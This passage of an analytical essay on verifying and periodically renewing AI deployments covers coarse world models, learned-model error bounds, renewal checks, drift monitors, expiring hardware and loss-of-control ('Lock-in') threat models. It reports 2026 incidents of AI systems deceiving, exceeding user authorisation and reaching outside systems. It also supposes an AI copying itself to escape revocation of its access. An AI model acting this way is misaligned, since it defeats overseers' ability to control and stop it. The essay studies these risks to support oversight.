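A modeller can simplify time as well as states. Applying the monthly table twelve times gives a yearly one. Starting from Control, the chances of being in Control, Dependence and Lock-in a year later are 87%, 12% and 0.88%. Starting from Dependence, they are 62%, 31% and 7.1%. Because Lock-in is permanent, any Lock-in that begins during a year is still present at the end of it, so the yearly model includes it by then.

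The yearly model can miss a brief loss of control that starts and ends between two steps. A run that enters Dependence in June and recovers by September appears in the model as Control followed by Control. Over ten years, 24% of runs are in Control at every year's end, but only 9% are in Control throughout. Almost two thirds of the runs that appear to stay in Control therefore include a lapse, and a check of G ¬lost on the yearly model would miss all of these lapses.

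To prevent this, the label on a coarse step has to describe the whole interval. The modeller could divide the years that begin and end in Control into those with a lapse (probability 8.2%) and those without (78.5%). The yearly model would then show that G ¬lost had been violated, but not how long the lapse lasted, so it could not express a requirement that humans regain control within three months.

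Coarse steps are even more dangerous when the property concerns what humans can do. If humans and AI systems each choose once a month in the simplified game, humans might have a winning strategy of revoking an AI system's access at the first sign of trouble. That strategy fails if the real system can copy itself elsewhere within an hour of that sign. The simplification is sound only if a single monthly choice by the AI systems covers everything they could do in a month, and the humans' choice does not rely on reacting faster than people can.

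### Learned models with measured error

A developer who learns a simplified model from data usually has no written description of the detailed system, so nobody can prove a simulation relation between the two. Researchers instead measure the model's prediction errors and prove a limit on the harm that errors of that size can do.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, bound the difference between the return that a policy earns in a learned world model and the return it earns in the real environment. Return is the sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The bound is

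$$\text{difference in return}\;\le\;L\cdot\frac{\ell_R/\gamma+K\,\ell_P}{1/D-\gamma}$$

Here L is the average length of an episode, ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the average errors in predicting rewards and next states, and K reflects how sharply values can change between similar states. Both errors are measured on data that an earlier policy collected. D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action, and it must be below 1/γ.

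The discount factor sets an effective horizon, and the bound weakens quickly as that horizon grows. With γ = 0.99, no action may become more than about 1% likelier than before. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps on average, the policy doesn't change, and the model predicts every next state perfectly. An average reward error of 0.001 then gives a bound of 101 on the difference in returns. That difference can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative.

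Delgrange and colleagues tested their training method on 57 Atari games with added randomness. It matched or beat two established methods overall and learned more accurate transitions than the established method that also trains a world model. A variant that trained the policy on imagined runs made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of both established methods. In his 2026 agenda, Delgrange acknowledges that this line of work does not yet offer practical algorithms that use the world model to act.

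They also built a small maze to show how a learned merge can go wrong. Two corridors end in cells where moving right earns the same reward. Moving up earns a large reward in the common corridor and a large penalty in the rare one. As long as the agent always moves right, the two cells have the same value, so training gives it no signal to distinguish them. PPO, a standard training method, merged the cells and kept moving right, for a return of about 4.8. The new method kept them separate, moved up only in the safe corridor, and earned about 8. A model trained while the AI systems happened to be cooperative could merge Control and Dependence in the same way.

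The theorem does not transfer easily to human control. It bounds return, which can be high on average even if a rare run ends in disaster. It also assumes that the environment eventually resets, as a game does, but permanent lock-in never resets. Delgrange and colleagues say that their results extend to other settings with a known stationary distribution, the long-run share of time in each state. In the three-state example, that distribution puts all its weight on Lock-in, so averaging errors over it would leave out any errors about how the world gets there.

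*REBA* (2026), which concerns planning when an agent sees only part of a continuous environment, bounds something closer to a safety claim, the probability of satisfying a specification. Its planner replaces each situation with a nearby prototype. This lowers the guaranteed probability by at most

$$2\sqrt{H\,L_T\,\varepsilon_{\text{map}}}$$

where ε_map is the largest distance between a situation and its prototype, and L_T limits how fast transition probabilities change with distance. If H is the number of steps, as it usually is in this field, then keeping the loss below one percentage point requires L_T × ε_map to be at most two in a million for twelve steps and four in a hundred million for 600. The full guarantee also subtracts terms for errors in learning the model.

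Another bound separates the kinds of error that the two merges illustrate. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from recorded data on many tasks. It divides the error in a policy's predicted value into three parts: information lost in compressing the state, mistakes in the learned transitions and rewards, and mistakes in identifying the task. The fitted rate above has the right average for the first year, but the merged state leaves out something the future depends on. The resulting error comes from compression, so better estimates of the rate would not remove it.

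### Sound bounds and the problem of scale

The merge with a range from 0 to 0.01 is a very small example of an interval abstraction. Dalrymple cites this technique in defence of his approach, arguing that a computer can derive sound probability bounds from a coarse model in finite time, even if the detailed model has uncountably many states. The bounds may be too loose to justify releasing an AI system, but then the system stays contained and the project fails without doing harm. He does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He wants AI systems to help search for proofs, and he thinks the hard problem is creating a framework for assembling world models from parts.

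Sceptics reply that being conservative gains little, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. If an AI system writes software, a conservative world model must reject all of its code unless the model can distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown vulnerability. Making that distinction may require a model nearly as intelligent as the AI system, and the more computation a model takes to run, the harder it is to prove anything about it. Defenders answer that a narrow specification needs only a narrow model. For instance, a detailed model of the human body could show whether a drug is toxic.

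The drug and stop-circuit examples favour the defenders because the detailed science exists and engineers can check a simplification against it. For a whole society, it is unclear what the simplification should be sound relative to. Dalrymple and colleagues describe world models that are verified abstractions of the laws of physics. They call the idea very ambitious, chiefly because of the computation required, and suggest building such models in layers, as science treats fluids as molecules and molecules as atoms. Nobody has a comparable series of models linking atoms to parliaments. Until someone does, the soundness of a social model remains an assumption that people have to support with evidence.

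A loose bound is also harmless only if a rejected system stays contained. A developer whose system is rejected because its bound is 11.4% could replace the range with the fitted rate, report 0.88% and pass. The fitted model would look better than the model with the range on the first year's data.

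## Limiting the deployment period and checking again

A second check after a year would reveal the fitted model's error. Operators can plan for such corrections by running an AI system for a limited period and then checking it again, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Verification is then easier because each check only has to cover the next period.

That saving is smaller than it seems, because the same paper requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and those effects can outlast the deployment. A drug that an AI system designs in month 11 may still be on sale ten years later. The check can stop at month 12 only if someone also shows that whatever the system leaves behind is acceptable.

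### What each period has to end with

The procedure has four steps:

1. The verifier checks the system for a fixed period, such as a year, and the operator receives permission to run it for that period only.
2. While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the world model's predictions.
3. Before the period ends, people establish what state the world is in. The verifier corrects the model where necessary and checks the next period from that state.
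4. If the system passes, the operator receives permission for another period. If it fails, or nobody completes the check in time, the system stops.

Fifty rounds of this could still be no more than fifty separate short checks. A system might pass every year until people could no longer stop it, and a failed check after that would change nothing. Each check must therefore also cover how the period ends. Let K be the set of states in which humans can refuse renewal and the lasting effects of the system are acceptable if they switch it off. Let μ give the probability of each state the world might be in now. The requirement for a period of T steps is

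$$P_\mu\big(\varphi\text{ is violated within }T\text{ steps, or }s_T\notin K\big)\le\varepsilon$$

K plays the same role as the terminal set in model predictive control. Each period ends with people still able to say no and live with the result, except with probability ε.

If K contains only Control, the three-state example fails in its first year, as it did with the terminal set. Whether K can also include Dependence depends on what happens when people switch the system off in that state.

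### Renewing after one year

Suppose the developer leaves out K and checks only for Lock-in during the coming year. The first check gives 0.88%, and the system passes. A year later, the developer runs the same program. It still starts from Control, so it gives 0.88% again, and will give the same result every year because the calculation doesn't use anything people have observed.

By then, the runs that have avoided Lock-in are a mix of 87.4% in Control and 12.6% in Dependence. Someone who knows only that Lock-in has not happened should start from that mix:

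$$0.874\times0.88\%+0.126\times7.1\%\approx1.66\%$$

| Assumed state at renewal | Risk of Lock-in in the next year | Verdict at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Control, as at launch | 0.88% | Pass |
| The actual mix of unlocked states | 1.66% | Fail |
| Dependence | 7.1% | Fail |

The first row is correct if people have checked that the world is in Control, but it is a mistake to assume this without checking. In his thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple prefers a guarantee that holds for every plausible set of initial conditions. By that standard, the figure is 7.1% as long as Dependence remains plausible.

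To pass, the developer must bring the probability of Dependence down from 12.6% to at most 1.9%. A drill like the one suggested for the power grid could provide the evidence. If a world in Control always passes the drill, the drill must detect at least 87% of the cases of Dependence. That is demanding, but far more achievable than predicting the next fifty years.

Renewal checks can substantially reduce the risk of Lock-in. Suppose people always identify the state correctly, and stopping the system in Dependence safely returns the world to Control before anyone restarts it. Fifty years of operation then carry a 36% risk of Lock-in, compared with 60% without checks.

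But 36% is still a long way from 1%, even though the system passed every renewal. The yearly limit applies to each year separately. With a true risk of 1% in each of fifty years, the total is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx39\%$$

Keeping the total risk to 1% over fifty years requires a yearly limit of about 0.02%. If the deployments have no planned end, the limit has to keep shrinking. It could start at 0.5% and halve each year, but by the tenth year the developer would have to show that the risk was below one in 100,000.

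### Effects that outlast shutdown

Switching off a system does not undo what it has changed. The people who used to do its work have found other jobs, the software it wrote is still running, and laws that ministers passed on its advice are still in force. Stopping an agent also does not repair the computers it has broken into. OpenAI notified over 100 institutions about rogue agents in the same weeks of 2026 in which it stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

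A claim about the world after shutdown has no end date, so it needs its own invariant or probability certificate. Providing one may be fairly easy early on, because people have recently lived without the system. After twenty years of delegation, nobody has recent experience of living without it, and a model of shutdown may be as speculative as a model of continued use.

Suppose that in the three-state example, a world in Control stays there once people switch the system off. A world in Dependence keeps its original monthly chances, perhaps because other AI systems take over the work, so one in eleven such worlds still ends in Lock-in. At month 12, 12.4% of runs are in Dependence, so one year of deployment followed by shutdown carries a total risk of

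$$0.88\%+\frac{12.4\%}{11}\approx2.0\%$$

The system now fails its first check. It would pass only if the chance that Dependence leads to Lock-in after shutdown were below about 0.9%, instead of 9.1%.

Shorter deployment periods would let people notice Dependence sooner, so they seem an obvious remedy. The table gives the risk per twelve months of operation, assuming people always identify the state correctly, renew deployment only in Control, and restart only after a recovery.

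| Length of each period | Shutdown ends Dependence safely | Dependence outlasts shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 2.2% |
| 3 months | 0.23% | 2.1% |
| 6 months | 0.50% | 2.1% |
| 12 months | 0.88% | 2.0% |

If shutdown ends Dependence, monthly checks remove the risk completely, because moving from Control to Lock-in takes at least two months. If shutdown does not end Dependence, checking more often does not help, because most of the harm then follows from entering Dependence, and a check can detect that only after it has happened.

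Renewal can also look safer than shutdown if its risk is counted for only one year. From Dependence, renewal carries a 7.1% risk of Lock-in over the next year, while shutdown carries a 9.1% risk over all time. But 31% of the renewed runs are still in Dependence a year later. If people shut the system down then, 9.1% of those runs also end in Lock-in, which brings the total risk for renewal to 9.9%.

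Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but the meaning of "doing nothing" can change between launch and renewal. At launch, it means never having had the system. At renewal, it could mean switching off a system that a hospital can no longer manage without, in which case renewal looks better the more dependent the hospital has become. Adding an absolute limit on risk would prevent a system from being renewed just because the hospital depends on it.

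### Watching whether the model still fits

The world model can become inaccurate before the next renewal. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the system as it runs and disabling it if there are signs that this has happened. In their example of a self-driving car, the monitor checks assumptions about the car's operating conditions and is meant to act before those assumptions fail. A backup system then takes over, with a more limited specification and a world model that assumes less.

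One way to build a monitor is to compare the model with a rival. After each observation o, the monitor multiplies a running score by the probability that the rival gave to that observation, divided by the probability that the model gave to it:

$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{rival}}(o_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1})}{P_{\text{model}}(o_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1})}$$

The score starts at 1, and the alarm goes off if it reaches 20. If the model is right, the score's expected value never rises, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

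Real changes can take much longer to detect. Suppose the monthly chance of slipping from Control into Dependence is 0.02 under the model and 0.04 under the rival. Each slip doubles the score, and each month without one lowers it by about 2%. If the rival is right, the score takes an average of about 380 months in Control (more than thirty years) to reach 20, so one year of observations from one world can't show that the rate has doubled.

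More observations make changes easier to detect, especially sudden ones. Suppose the transition table describes individual organisations, and a monitor follows a thousand of them in Control. The expected number of slips is 20 a month, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the rate suddenly doubles, the expected number rises to 40, and the monitor will probably raise the alarm in the first month.

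Now suppose the rate grows by 1% a month, so that it takes almost six years to double. The expected number of slips next month is 20.2, which nobody could distinguish from 20. If the alarm goes off at three standard deviations above normal, the expected number takes 51 months to reach that level. A monitor that adds up the small excesses from month to month would raise the alarm after about 25 months. But the rate reaches 0.0228 after about 13 months, and the yearly risk of Lock-in then exceeds 1%. Even with the better monitor, the organisations would be over the limit for about a year before the alarm went off.

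Renewal can hide this drift. If the developer updates the model to the current rate each year and compares new data only with the updated model, the excess over the following year is about one standard deviation, and the monitor may detect nothing unusual for many years. The updated model is the right one for calculating next year's risk, but the developer should keep comparing the data with the original model too. The people who grade the drills can drift in the same way, by accepting slightly worse performance each year.

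The monitor needs to raise fewer alarms if the model allows a range of behaviour. If the verifier has already proved the specification for every slip rate between 0.01 and 0.04, a drift from 0.02 to 0.03 does not invalidate the proof, and the monitor only has to detect rates outside the range. The drawback is that the initial bound is weaker.

The monitors that AI companies use today mostly look for misbehaviour by the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activity at every token and pass concerns to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers. It looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive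 behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards, so it would not detect that users were forgetting how to work without an AI system that behaved perfectly.

### Hardware that stops by default

An ordinary off switch works only if someone presses it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that is provably time-limited, or "mortal", as one of several useful near-term projects that need no complex specification or world model. They do not describe a mechanism in detail, but one possibility is a chip that runs only with a signed permit and checks the permit's expiry date against a clock that the AI system cannot change. They do describe components that erase their private keys when they detect tampering, which could make the permit useless to a thief.

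Time-limited hardware stops the system unless someone decides to keep it running, which is valuable in a passive loss of control. OpenAI has a software system with a similar default. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's models must request permission from a central service before responding, and that the requests are blocked if that service fails.

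A proof about a chip does not cover copies of the AI system on other chips. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Expiry can itself be dangerous, for instance in a moving car, so the hardware also needs a backup controller. Like the six-month rule on delegation, expiry achieves nothing if officials renew every permit without reading it.

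### Can people refuse in practice?

Refusing renewal becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on a system. Suppose a government values avoiding Lock-in at 1,000 units. If stopping the system loses 10 units, stopping is worthwhile whenever it removes more than a 1% risk of Lock-in. If dependence raises the loss to 100 units, stopping is worthwhile only when it removes more than a 10% risk. The written limit may still be 1%, but the government now has a strong incentive to raise it.

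Anthropic has already changed a rule of this kind under competitive pressure. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A developer can therefore withdraw a promise to stop before it has to keep it. Anthropic may still pause in some cases. It later delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

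OpenAI paused training twice in three months. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security. In September it paused training of its most powerful models after one of them reached an outside chatbot, and it resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users authorised. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

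These decisions are good evidence that a leading developer can interrupt expensive work and accept a competitive disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that it could stop once people depend on its AI. OpenAI interrupted training and research and withheld a model that the public had never used, so no hospital or power grid had to manage without it. Both pauses also followed visible incidents, which a slow decline in human skills may never produce.

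OpenAI then came closer to a renewal rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the context changes, the argument needs checking again. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines allow for this by planning to pause all related runs when a new problem might invalidate the case. A colleague must also write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

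The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the September proposal is evidence of what the company thinks it should do, not evidence that a safety case has ever stopped a system people relied on. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to the public. Dependence on a model starts to grow once it reaches the public, when it has no further stage to advance to.

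OpenAI has since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. A threshold triggers a check when a model's capabilities change, but society can grow more dependent on a model that stays the same. In that case, only a fixed expiry date would prompt a new check.

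Who decides also matters, because OpenAI's own senior staff hold the vetoes and the company earns money by releasing models. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 of its launches before he resigned, wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind them.

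Later reviewers may find it harder to say no because they will depend on AI systems. OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. It has also warned that humans may lose practical control over AI development as AI does more of the research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Reviewers might then need the models' help to judge whether to stop them, and stopping them would also interrupt the company's defences.

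The 2026 pauses did not test that situation. An operator could test it by including a shutdown in every permitted deployment period, such as one week a year in which people do the work without the system. The first shutdown should come early, while the people who used to do the work are still there.
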